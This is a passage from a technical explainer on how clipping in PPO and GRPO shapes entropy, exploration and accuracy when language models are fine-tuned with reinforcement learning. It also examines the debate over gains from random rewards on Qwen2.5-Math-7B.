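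Repeated rounds also compound the slight asymmetry between the two thresholds. If an unlikely token alternately rises and falls by 20 percent, only 13 percent of its original probability remains after 50 such pairs of rounds. With gains of 28 percent and losses of 20 percent, its probability would more than triple. If 20 percent gains and losses instead occur at random with equal chances, most of these tokens become less likely, but a few gain enough to keep the average probability unchanged.

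These calculations assume that tokens reach their clipping thresholds, which was rare in Chen and colleagues' training. If an unlikely token gains 2 percent in a round, the learning rate limits its growth, and it makes no difference whether clipping would have stopped the token's own gradient at a gain of 20 percent or 28 percent.

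## How does clipping change entropy and exploration?

The DAPO researchers attributed the rapid fall in entropy they saw with ordinary GRPO to the upper clipping threshold. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, finds that clipping at the lower threshold raises entropy and clipping at the upper threshold lowers it, each compared with the same update without that clip. With the usual equal thresholds, clipping at the upper threshold has the larger effect, so clipping lowers entropy overall.

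GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of responses in a group, so it learns little when low entropy makes those responses nearly identical. But entropy also falls for reasons unrelated to clipping, and a policy can have high entropy without finding better answers.

### How one update changes entropy

Suppose the policy chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy $H$ of this choice is 0.394. Raising one token's logit by a small amount $x$ changes the entropy by about $-Q(a)\,x$, where

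$$Q(a)=\pi(a)\,\big(\log\pi(a)+H\big)$$

$Q$ is $0.9\times(-0.105+0.394)=0.260$ for the likely token (the head) and $0.05\times(-2.996+0.394)=-0.130$ for each of the two unlikely tokens (the tail). Raising the head's logit therefore lowers entropy, while raising a tail token's logit increases it. $Q$ changes sign at a probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.67 here. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity and uses it to predict which tokens raise entropy.

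A policy gradient update changes all the logits at once. To make token $a$ more likely, it raises that token's logit in proportion to $1-\pi(a)$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. A push of strength $c$ on $\log\pi(a)$ then changes entropy by about

$$c\,\big(\bar Q-Q(a)\big),\qquad \bar Q=\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)$$

In the example, $\bar Q$ is 0.221. The table gives the change in entropy per unit of push.

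| Token | Push up | Push down |
|---|---|---|
| Head, probability 0.9 | −0.039 | +0.039 |
| Either tail token, probability 0.05 | +0.351 | −0.351 |

An upward push on a tail token changes entropy nine times as much as the same push on the head, and in the opposite direction. But the policy samples the head nine times as often as the two tail tokens together, so if every sampled token gets the same upward push, the average effect is $0.9\times(-0.039)+0.1\times0.351=0$. Entropy changes to first order only if something treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, which both the reward and the clip can do.

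### What the two clips remove

Park and colleagues split the entropy change in a state $s$ into three parts:

$$\Delta H\approx\eta\,d(s)\Big(\underbrace{-\operatorname{Cov}(A,Q)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[A^-(\bar Q-Q)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{low}}\big]}_{\text{clip-low}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[A^+(\bar Q-Q)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{high}}\big]}_{\text{clip-high}}\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d(s)$ is the expected number of times the old policy visits the state. $A^+$ is the advantage when it is positive, $A^-$ is the advantage's absolute value when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The indicator $\mathbf 1_{\text{low}}$ is 1 for tokens below the lower threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf 1_{\text{high}}$ is 1 for tokens above the upper threshold and 0 otherwise. The averages are over tokens drawn from the current policy, but the advantages come from the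 original batch.

Random rewards make the first part zero, so only the two clips affect entropy. Suppose one tail token in the example has fallen below its lower threshold. Clip-low then leaves a net upward push on it, which changes entropy by $0.05\times0.351\mu$, or about $+0.018\mu$, per unit of learning rate, where $\mu$ is again the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. If the token has instead risen above its upper threshold, clip-high leaves a net downward push, and the change is about $-0.018\mu$.

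Clip-high and clip-low have effects of different sizes even when their thresholds are equal. A tail token with an old probability of 0.05 has a probability of 0.06 at the upper threshold and 0.04 at the lower one. Repeating the calculation at those two points gives about $-0.022\mu$ for clip-high and $+0.013\mu$ for clip-low. An unlikely token also needs a slightly smaller change in its logit to reach a ratio of 1.2 than to reach 0.8. These two asymmetries probably explain part of why clip-high has the larger effect.

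The formula assumes that every token in every state has its own logit, so an update in one state cannot affect another, whereas a real network shares its parameters across states. It also assumes that all responses have the same length, and it keeps only effects proportional to the learning rate. Park and colleagues repeat the derivation for the natural policy gradient, which rescales the step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. The weight $\bar Q-Q(a)$ then becomes $-\log\pi(a)-H$, which is −0.29 for the head and 2.60 for a tail token, so both signs stay the same.

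### Why the signs need one dominant token

Clip-low raises entropy only if the tokens below the lower threshold have, on average, a $Q$ smaller than $\bar Q$. Clip-high lowers entropy under the same condition for tokens above the upper threshold. The head does not meet this condition, but tail tokens do, because their $Q$ is negative and $\bar Q$ is never negative.

If the head's probability rose from 0.74 to 0.9 within a round, its ratio would be 1.22, and clip-high would remove the upward pushes on it. Those pushes would have lowered entropy further, so in this case clip-high raises entropy, by about $0.035\mu$. This cannot happen when the head starts above 0.833, because its ratio cannot reach 1.2.

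A flatter policy also allows the opposite exception, in which clip-low lowers entropy. Suppose the current probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely token can have started the round at 0.63 and fallen below its lower threshold. Clip-low then removes the updates that would lower that token's probability further, which lowers entropy. If all tokens are equally likely, $Q$ is zero for every token and neither clip has a first-order effect on entropy.

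Park and colleagues tested the uniform case by training a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform, on random rewards. With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping almost never occurred, so they reduced $\epsilon$ to 0.02. Entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data, whether they used both clips or only one. The same training clearly changes the entropy of pretrained models. This supports the argument about the shape of the distribution, although other differences between untrained and pretrained networks could affect the result.

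The formal theorem requires one token to have a very high probability. The threshold depends on vocabulary size, and for 150,000 tokens it is about 98.7 percent. Park and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has such a token while training it on GSM8K.

| Probability of the most likely token | Before training | After 360 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 88% of positions | 97% |
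| At least 0.9 | 78% | 92% |
| At least 0.99 | 63% | 86% |

Most positions satisfy the condition or come close, but the positions where it fails contribute much of the entropy. A 50–50 choice has about twelve times the entropy of a 99-to-1 choice, which has only 0.056 nats. The theorem therefore does not cover the positions where the model chooses between two approaches to a problem.

The theorem also covers only one step on one sampled token, which must be the head. This makes the result almost vacuous for the ordinary policy gradient. When the head is at 99 percent, a step large enough to move a 50–50 choice to 73–27 would change the tail tokens' ratios by at most about 2 percent, so no token would reach a threshold and both clip terms would be zero. The result is more informative for the natural gradient, where a step of the same size could reduce the tail tokens' ratios by more than 60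 percent. The proof also shows more generally that the signs are right whenever the clipped tokens are less likely than $e^{-H}$, but how often that holds in a real network is an empirical question.

### Tests on trained models

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K questions with random rewards, giving each response a reward of 1 with a probability of 50 percent. They used eight responses per question, 16 updates per batch and three random seeds. Entropy rose when they tightened the lower clip or loosened the upper clip, and fell when they loosened the lower clip or tightened the upper clip. With both thresholds at 0.2, entropy fell.

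Entropy also fell when the chance of a reward was 30 or 70 percent, and when rewards were drawn from a bell curve. Small Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under random rewards with equal clipping thresholds, so the effect was not specific to Qwen. Adding a weak KL penalty towards the reference policy did not change whether each of the two clips raised or lowered entropy.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with true rewards, switching off one clip at a time. Removing clip-high raised entropy relative to the usual clip, and removing clip-low lowered it. With only clip-low on, entropy fell over the course of this training, but it rose when a smaller model was trained with random rewards. This suggests that the true reward lowered entropy by more than clip-low raised it, although the difference in model size makes the comparison imperfect.

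#### An intervention on cloned training states

Once two training runs have different policies, they sample different responses, so a later difference in entropy may not come directly from the clip. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a single update instead of comparing whole runs. They took a checkpoint of Qwen2.5-3B and made one ordinary update on a batch with true rewards. They then copied the parameters, the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the data and their order, and the random-number state, which together are everything that affects the next update.

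From this common starting point, they made the second update in four ways: with no clip, clip-low only, clip-high only, and both. They measured the entropy of the four resulting models on the same text. They used the AdamW optimiser, a variant of Adam that most language-model training uses, so the test included the momentum and shared parameters that the theory leaves out. The averages below cover 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, with about 397,000 response tokens.

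| Clip added | Other clip | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-low | off | +0.00054 |
| Clip-low | on | +0.00064 |
| Clip-high | off | −0.00157 |
| Clip-high | on | −0.00148 |

This comparison is the strongest evidence that clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it, because the four models differ only in how one update was clipped. Each clip had nearly the same effect with or without the other, and clip-high's effect was two to three times as large as clip-low's. Together they lowered entropy by 0.00094.

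The experiment does not measure how the effect accumulates. Later updates on the same batch have more ratios past the thresholds, and over many rounds the size of both effects changes with the shape of the policy's distribution. The published averages also have no measure of spread, so some of the 18 combinations may have shown the opposite result.

### Why entropy can rise without the clip

The first-order formula predicts no change at all under random rewards without clipping. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose in such training. With the clip, it fell steadily. They explain the rise with a second-order effect, proportional to the square of the step size $\eta$. For a group of $G$ responses, their theorem gives an expected change of

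$$\mathbb E[\Delta H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

where $\Phi$ depends on how unequal the old probabilities are. For two tokens with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$,

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, $\Phi$ is positive and entropy falls on average. Outside that range, $\Phi$ is negative and entropy rises.

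Random rewards can raise a language model's average entropy even though they push the logits in no preferred direction. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and random rewards are equally likely to raise or lower the difference between their logits by 0.5. If the tokens start at 50–50, either change lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.663. If they start at 90–10, a change in favour of the likely token lowers entropy from 0.325 to 0.236, but a change against it raises entropy to 0.431. The average of these two results is 0.333, slightly higher than at the start. Most positions in a language model are like the second case, with one token dominating.

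The entropy gain is very small for realistic steps. If the logit difference moves by 0.02, entropy at a 90–10 split rises by about 0.00001 on average, so a visible increase requires many steps or much larger ones.

Chen and colleagues' theorem for clipped training adds a term that depends on how often, and by how much, responses with positive advantages exceed the upper threshold. The theorem gives an upper bound on the change in entropy, so it guarantees that entropy falls only if the bound is negative. They verify that it is negative in practical settings and conclude that clipping under random rewards reduces entropy.

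That conclusion is too general, because the theorem concerns upper clipping and the experiments compare equal thresholds with no clip. Park and colleagues show that the same algorithm can raise entropy under random rewards if clip-low is strong enough relative to clip-high. The two theories are otherwise compatible. The second-order effect explains how entropy changes without a clip, and the first-order terms explain why adding a symmetric clip can reverse the direction of that change.

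### The reward also lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation of entropy collapse in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Chen and colleagues summarise their formula, up to the step size, as

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}},A\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely responses tend to have high advantages, which makes the covariance positive, and rises when unlikely responses do better. The formula does not include the clip. With random rewards the covariance is zero, so this account cannot explain the fall in entropy that Chen and colleagues observed, but real rewards usually depend on what the model writes.

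The three-token example gives a sense of scale. Suppose answers that continue with the head are right 80 percent of the time and answers that continue with a tail token are right 40 percent of the time. The overall rate is 76 percent. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the head has an average advantage of 0.04 and a tail token has −0.36. The reward part of Park and colleagues' formula is then

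$$0.9\times0.04\times(-0.039)+0.1\times(-0.36)\times0.351=-0.014$$

If one of the two tail tokens is also above its upper threshold, clip-high adds only about −0.0017 to the entropy change. That token is in a correct answer 40 percent of the time, with an advantage of 0.24, so the size of the change is $0.05\times0.4\times0.24\times0.351$. In this example the reward lowers entropy eight times as much as clip-high does, even though the clip acts on half of the tail.

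#### Collapse without clipping

Entropy can fall by a large amount even when the clip is inactive, as it is in training with one update per batch. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on DAPO's mathematics data, and entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12. Ordinary GRPO training in the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues was also strictly on-policy, and entropy still decayed to very low levels.

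Jin and colleagues also varied the number of updates per batch and the clipping thresholds. The table shows entropy at the end of training and accuracy over 64 samples per problem, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The runs from the third row on appear to use four updates per batch.

| Training | Final entropy | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
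| Four updates, both thresholds 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper threshold loosened to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower threshold loosened to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower threshold tightened to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clip | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

All three changes to a single threshold moved entropy in the direction Park and colleagues predict. Removing the whole clip raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.067, which is consistent with symmetric clipping lowering entropy overall. But entropy still ended far below its starting value, so most of the fall happened even without the clip.

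Clip-higher, which loosens the upper threshold a little, raised entropy above its starting value, whereas removing both thresholds did not keep it from falling. A possible explanation from the decomposition is that clip-higher weakens the clip that lowers entropy and keeps the one that raises it, while removing clipping loses both. The balance between these two effects seems to vary between setups. In Park and colleagues' true-reward training of the 3B model, entropy fell even with clip-high switched off.

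#### Are positive advantages the cause?

Jin and colleagues propose that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They argue that the policy mostly samples likely tokens, so reinforcing sampled tokens concentrates the distribution, while suppressing them spreads it out. Consistent with this, training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more left an entropy of 0.015 in their experiments, and training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less raised it to 0.884.

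As the three-token example shows, giving every sampled token the same positive push has no average effect on entropy, because rare tokens appear less often but change entropy more when they do. Jin and colleagues' derivation loses this cancellation by replacing the average over sampled tokens with the gradient from one sampled token. A positive advantage lowers entropy on average only if correct answers contain likely tokens more often than the policy normally produces them.

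The explanation again depends on the covariance between probability and advantage. In the example with success rates of 80 and 40 percent, the head appears in 95 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of all answers, so reinforcing correct answers lowers entropy. Suppressing wrong answers also lowers entropy, because 25 percent of them contain a tail token, and this accounts for about three quarters of the total fall. Jin and colleagues, however, saw entropy rise sharply when they trained only on negative advantages. Perhaps wrong answers in their training were not richer in unlikely tokens, or perhaps effects that a one-step formula ignores built up over the run.

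Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for the token-level explanation. For correct responses, entropy fell when they kept only the updates from tokens with a positive $Q$ and rose when they kept only those from tokens with a negative $Q$. The pattern reversed for wrong responses. A positive advantage can therefore raise or lower entropy, depending on how likely the token is.

Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed, removes the gradients of a small share of tokens whose log-probability and advantage have a high covariance. Despite its name, it doesn't select tokens by their ratios. When Jin and colleagues trained with Clip-Cov, entropy ended at 0.209, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. As a control, they removed the gradients of the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, and entropy ended at 0.058. The sign of the advantage explains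 some of the benefit, but selecting tokens by covariance made a much larger difference.

These results suggest that the reward causes most of the entropy collapse in ordinary training and that symmetric clipping adds to it. Clipping is still a useful way to control entropy, because changing a threshold affects entropy at every update. Loosening the upper threshold prevents collapse, but this is not evidence that the upper threshold caused it, since loosening it can also counteract a collapse that has another cause.

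### Does higher entropy mean useful exploration?

Mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, and pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can together separate accuracy from variety. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a mean accuracy of 50 percent, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first has a pass@32 of 50 percent and the second almost certainly reaches 100 percent. A higher pass@k at the same mean means that a model's correct answers cover more problems.

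Park and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's mathematics data with true rewards. The table averages three runs per setting over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Average mean@32 | Average pass@32 | AIME 2024 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds 0.2 | 38.0 | 53.5 | 26.3 |
| Without clip-high | 38.2 | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Without clip-low | 35.6 | 50.2 | 24.9 |

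Removing clip-high raised average pass@32 by 5 points and left mean@32 almost unchanged. Removing clip-low lowered both, although three runs per setting are few for differences of this size. Removing clip-high raised pass@32 by about 12 points on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 88.3 to 85.7 on MATH500. On most benchmarks, pass@32 tended to decline during training, so the higher entropy mainly helped the model keep variety that it would otherwise have lost.

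In a second experiment, Park and colleagues varied the thresholds more finely, training the 3B model with 15 combinations of $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ (0.2, 0.25 or 0.3) and $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ (five values between 0.1 and 0.3). On the GSM8K test questions, settings with higher entropy consistently had higher pass@32 scores, but mean@32 did not clearly rise or fall with entropy.

Entropy changed abruptly between two of the lower thresholds in their grid, although they describe the thresholds as a way to adjust it continuously. With $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.1$, entropy exploded at all three upper thresholds, but it did not at 0.15. A trainer who tightens the lower clip to prevent entropy collapse may therefore make entropy explode instead.

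#### Where the relationship fails

Jin and colleagues found a less consistent relationship. Entropy was a good measure of how varied the text was, with an average correlation of 0.87 with the share of distinct word sequences, but a poor guide to performance. Its correlation with pass@64 ranged from −0.10 to 0.42 across the five mathematics benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the correlation was −0.72, and on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it was −0.62.

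These correlations compare models at different points in training, when entropy and skill change together. A model that gets better at programming while its entropy falls will show a negative correlation even if entropy has no effect. Comparing finished runs avoids part of this problem but gives a similar result. Clip-higher raised pass@64 on mathematics from 71.3 to 73.8 but lowered mean@64 on LiveCodeBench from 12.4 to 5.9. The models had trained only on mathematics, and the tests sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. One badly chosen token can break a program, so high entropy may reduce accuracy more in programming than in written solutions.

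The mathematics results also show that total entropy is an incomplete measure of exploration. Training with one update per batch ended at an entropy of 0.118 and reached a pass@64 of 74.4. Clip-higher ended with more than four times the entropy and a slightly lower pass@64. Uncertainty about a synonym or a formatting choice raises entropy just as uncertainty about the method of solution does, but only uncertainty about the method is likely to help the model solve a problem it would otherwise miss.

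Some variety still seems useful during training. Wang and colleagues (2026) limited the updates that changed entropy most, and fewer problems had answers that were all correct or all incorrect than with ordinary GRPO. A policy that keeps some variety therefore gets a reward signal from more of its data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their simpler method raised mean@32 on AIME 2024 from 16.9 to 19.7 and pass@32 from 50.0 to 56.7. The improvement may come partly from removing extreme updates, not only from higher entropy.

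Low entropy is not necessary for high accuracy either. Jin and colleagues added an adjustable entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy falls below its starting value. With the bonus, entropy ended at 0.31 instead of 0.018, and average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 percent instead of 45.0. This counts against the view that lower entropy consistently accompanies better performance, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Cui and colleagues.

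Chen and colleagues also found no fixed relationship between entropy and accuracy under random rewards. Accuracy often rose in unclipped runs, where entropy increased, but it sometimes also rose in clipped runs, where entropy decreased. When they trained the same model on harder problems, accuracy fluctuated without a clear gain. They argue that concentrating the policy helps when its most likely answers are already correct and can hurt when they are wrong.

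Entropy collapse can also make a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct answers higher average token probabilities than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO training, the probabilities were higher for both correct and wrong answers, and the gap between them was smaller. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, and an entropy penalty made it worse.

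## Can clipping make a model improve on random rewards?

In June 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became much better at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. They suspected that clipping caused the improvement, because without it the gradient averages to zero under such rewards. Researchers have since disputed this explanation, and some question whether the gain is reliable.

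The derivation above showed that clipping has a nonzero average effect under random rewards. That effect can raise accuracy only if it is large enough relative to the noise of random updates and favours behaviour that leads to correct answers.

### A gain of 21 points

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on math problems and changed only the reward rule. The table shows the gains on MATH500 after 300 steps, from a starting accuracy of 49.4 percent.

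| A response earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Every reward rule except the coin flip depends on the response. Even a wrong answer can carry some information, because it may be close to the right one and the model has to finish a solution to produce it.

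Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the answers rewarded by the coin flip are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too. The many correct answers that happen to be rewarded therefore don't explain the coin-flip result.

Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model did not change. At 0.001, about 98 percent of groups of 16 responses contain no reward and contribute nothing to the gradient. An optimiser such as Adam could still move the model a long way on so little data, because it rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

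The gain was much smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points, or about three of the exam's 30 problems, and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The gain also did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo model families, which improved little or got worse under random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one.

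### More solutions written as code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH500 solutions. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote the output it predicted. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model was right in 60.9 percent of the solutions with code and 28.0 percent of the others. A table in the paper gives 35.0 percent for the others, but only 28.0 matches the overall accuracy of 49.4 percent. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

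We can use the published percentages for one random-reward run to work out where the improvement came from. The table compares the model's solutions before training and at step 150, when its accuracy was 65.0 percent.

| Method before and after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code, then words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
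| Words, then words | 33 | 15 | 31 |

Sixty-four of the 78 additional correct answers came from problems where the model switched from words to code. It did slightly worse on problems where it used code both before and after training. The model seems to have learnt to choose code, its better method, more often, with no sign that it got better at using it. These groups of problems depend on what the model did after training, so they may also differ in difficulty.

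A prompt can have much the same effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues forced the untrained model to begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6 to 22.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92 percent of its solutions, although it was right more often without code.

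These differences fit the idea that training on random rewards strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. That helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the method it usually uses is also its better one, and should not help Qwen2.5-7B. But the differences don't show that clipping is the cause, since any process that concentrates the policy on its usual behaviour would produce the same pattern.

The headroom argument also applies only weakly to a choice that starts at 65–35. If the model chooses between code and words at a single token, the code token starts at a probability of 0.65 and can reach its upper threshold of 0.78. We can repeat the two-token calculation from the discussion of clipping bias with this starting probability and a logit change of 0.4. The push back from clipping is then about a quarter stronger when code becomes less likely than when it becomes more likely, compared with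 nearly twice as strong for the token at 0.85. The preference for code would therefore start small and grow as code became more common.

### What happened without the clip

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways: switching it off in the software, enlarging the minibatch to cover the whole batch of responses, and shrinking the batch to the size of one minibatch. The last two changes leave a single update per batch, which the clip cannot affect. In their published comparison, accuracy and code reasoning rose in the run with clipping, but the runs without it did not show the same pattern over 650 steps.

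Using three methods was sensible because each has a different side effect. Switching off the clip still leaves several updates on old data. A larger minibatch averages more responses into each update and reduces the number of updates. Shrinking the batch while keeping the minibatch the same means collecting new responses more often. If all three changes remove the gain, the most obvious thing they have in common is the absence of clipping.

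Some unclipped runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. Mao and colleagues note in their account of the paper that a few reached high accuracy. A run can therefore improve without clipping. Clipping could still make improvement more likely, but because results vary between seeds, testing that requires comparing many runs with and without it.

In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept the main numbers but attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping bias more confidently. They also warn in the new abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

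### Algorithms without clipping

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan et al., 2025) used random rewards to compare four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B: PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, and RLOO and REBEL, which do not.

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. For a group of $G$ responses, its advantage is

$$R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

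REBEL compares two responses to the same prompt. It trains the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference between their rewards times a step size. If the rewards are random, that difference is zero on average, so the best fit is no change.

Oertell and colleagues found that RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy when rewards were correct and did not change it when rewards were random. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO could change accuracy considerably in either direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. They concluded that heuristics such as clipping and normalisation make PPO and GRPO depart from the true policy gradient.

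Normalisation is unlikely to explain improvement under random rewards. As the formula shows, RLOO's advantage differs from GRPO's only by a positive factor for each group, because GRPO divides $R_i-\bar R$ by the standard deviation. When the rewards are independent of the responses, both advantages average to zero. The factor still affects the step size. For example, if eight of the 16 responses in a group receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, GRPO's advantages are ±1 and RLOO's are about ±0.53.

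The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of clipping either. GRPO might have varied more in accuracy because it took larger steps or used each batch more times. Even if the average gradient is zero, accuracy can change over a single run, because unbiased random updates can still move a model far from its starting point.

In the second experiment, a bandit problem with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while an ordinary policy gradient method showed no preference. This agrees with the uneven correction in the two-token example. The result shows that GRPO can favour likely choices even when there is nothing to learn, but not that the preference is strong enough to change how a language model solves problems.

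### A replication with the opposite result

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) followed the settings of Shao and colleagues and obtained nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved when trained on random rewards without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. They concluded that clipping bias does not cause the gains.

Models outside the Qwen-Math family also improved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which trained well with clipping in the stability experiments described earlier, improved early in training on past AIME problems. So did the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no clear gain on these harder problems, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make comparable gains even on the easier data.

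The two reasoning models may have improved because their solutions became shorter. Chen and colleagues limited the models' responses to 8,192 tokens, and a model that often reaches that limit can score higher by writing less. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the models' reasoning improved.

#### Testing the bound

Besides these experiments, Chen and colleagues rely on the bound introduced in the discussion of stability. For a response of $L$ tokens with advantage $A$, it compares the unclipped surrogate with the correction from upper clipping:

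$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{L}r_tA,\qquad C^+=\sum_{t:\,r_t>1+\epsilon}(1+\epsilon-r_t)\,A$$

The bound is a lower limit on $\mathbb E|N|/\mathbb E|C^+|$. The limit is 17.15 with 4,096 tokens, 16 responses per group, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a smallest token probability of one in a million and 0.1 percent of ratios above 1.2. This calculation uses 3.75 as the largest possible advantage, but under the paper's own definition the largest value in a group of 16 is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, which lowers the limit to 16.6. If 1 percent of ratios were above 1.2, the limit would be about 5.

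The following objections do not come from any of these papers. As noted earlier, the unclipped part largely cancels under random rewards, and $\mathbb E|N|$ does not account for this. The cancellation happens even within a single group. Early in a round, when the ratios are close to 1, $N$ is roughly the response's length times its advantage, so for responses of equal length these values sum to nearly zero.

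The definition of $C^+$ also hides the bias because it includes tokens with both positive and negative advantages. Under random rewards, it also averages to zero if advantages are unrelated to ratios. The real objective applies the upper clip only when the advantage is positive, so the correction always has the same sign. The bound still holds for this smaller set of tokens, but it limits only the absolute size of the corrections and doesn't determine whether they have a consistent direction.

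A rough estimate shows how much the direction of the clipped gradients matters. Each batch has 128 questions with 16 responses each, or about 8.4 million tokens if every response has 4,096 tokens. If the token gradients are equally large but point in unrelated directions, their sum is about 2,900 times as large as one gradient. A clip fraction of 0.1 percent removes about 8,400 gradients. Removing them changes the sum by about 3 percent of its size if they also point in unrelated directions, but by nearly three times its size if they all point the same way.

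Real gradients lie between these extremes. A consistent change grows faster than noise over many rounds, so if 2 percent of the gradient that clipping removes pointed in a common direction, the effect of clipping would match the accumulated noise after 300 rounds. Gradients within a response may be correlated, which would increase the noise and raise the percentage needed.

This shows only that a ratio of 17 is compatible with either answer. Nobody in the dispute has measured how much of the gains clipping caused. Chen and colleagues' experiments without the clip are much better evidence for their conclusion than the bound is.

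#### Does reward misalignment explain the gains?

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose an explanation based on how often the model is already right. They imagine a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct. With correct rewards, the correct responses would together score

$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

above the group average. Random rewards miss some correct responses and reward some wrong ones. The paper calls the resulting loss the damage, and proves that it has an expected value of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ and a variance of $n_c(G-n_c)/4G$.

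For a model that is right more than half the time, both numbers fall as it gets better. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why stronger models train more smoothly on random rewards and are more likely to improve.

The formula supports the first explanation better than the second. The expected damage equals the score that correct rewards would have given. Both are 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The expected damage is smaller for the stronger model only because correct rewards would have given it a lower score, and the average push towards correct answers is zero in both cases.

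The standard deviation of that push does fall, from 1 with 8 correct responses to 0.66 with 14, which is consistent with the smoother training of strong models. But the formula also gives 0.66 for a model with only 2 correct responses, so the reduction is not specific to strong models.

A further theorem shows that this symmetry doesn't hold for strong models, where more of the damage occurs in groups with more unrewarded correct answers than rewarded wrong ones. The average damage is still the same. Any gain from random rewards must therefore come from some other effect, such as a more concentrated policy or updates on one problem carrying over to similar ones.

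### Has the model memorised the test?

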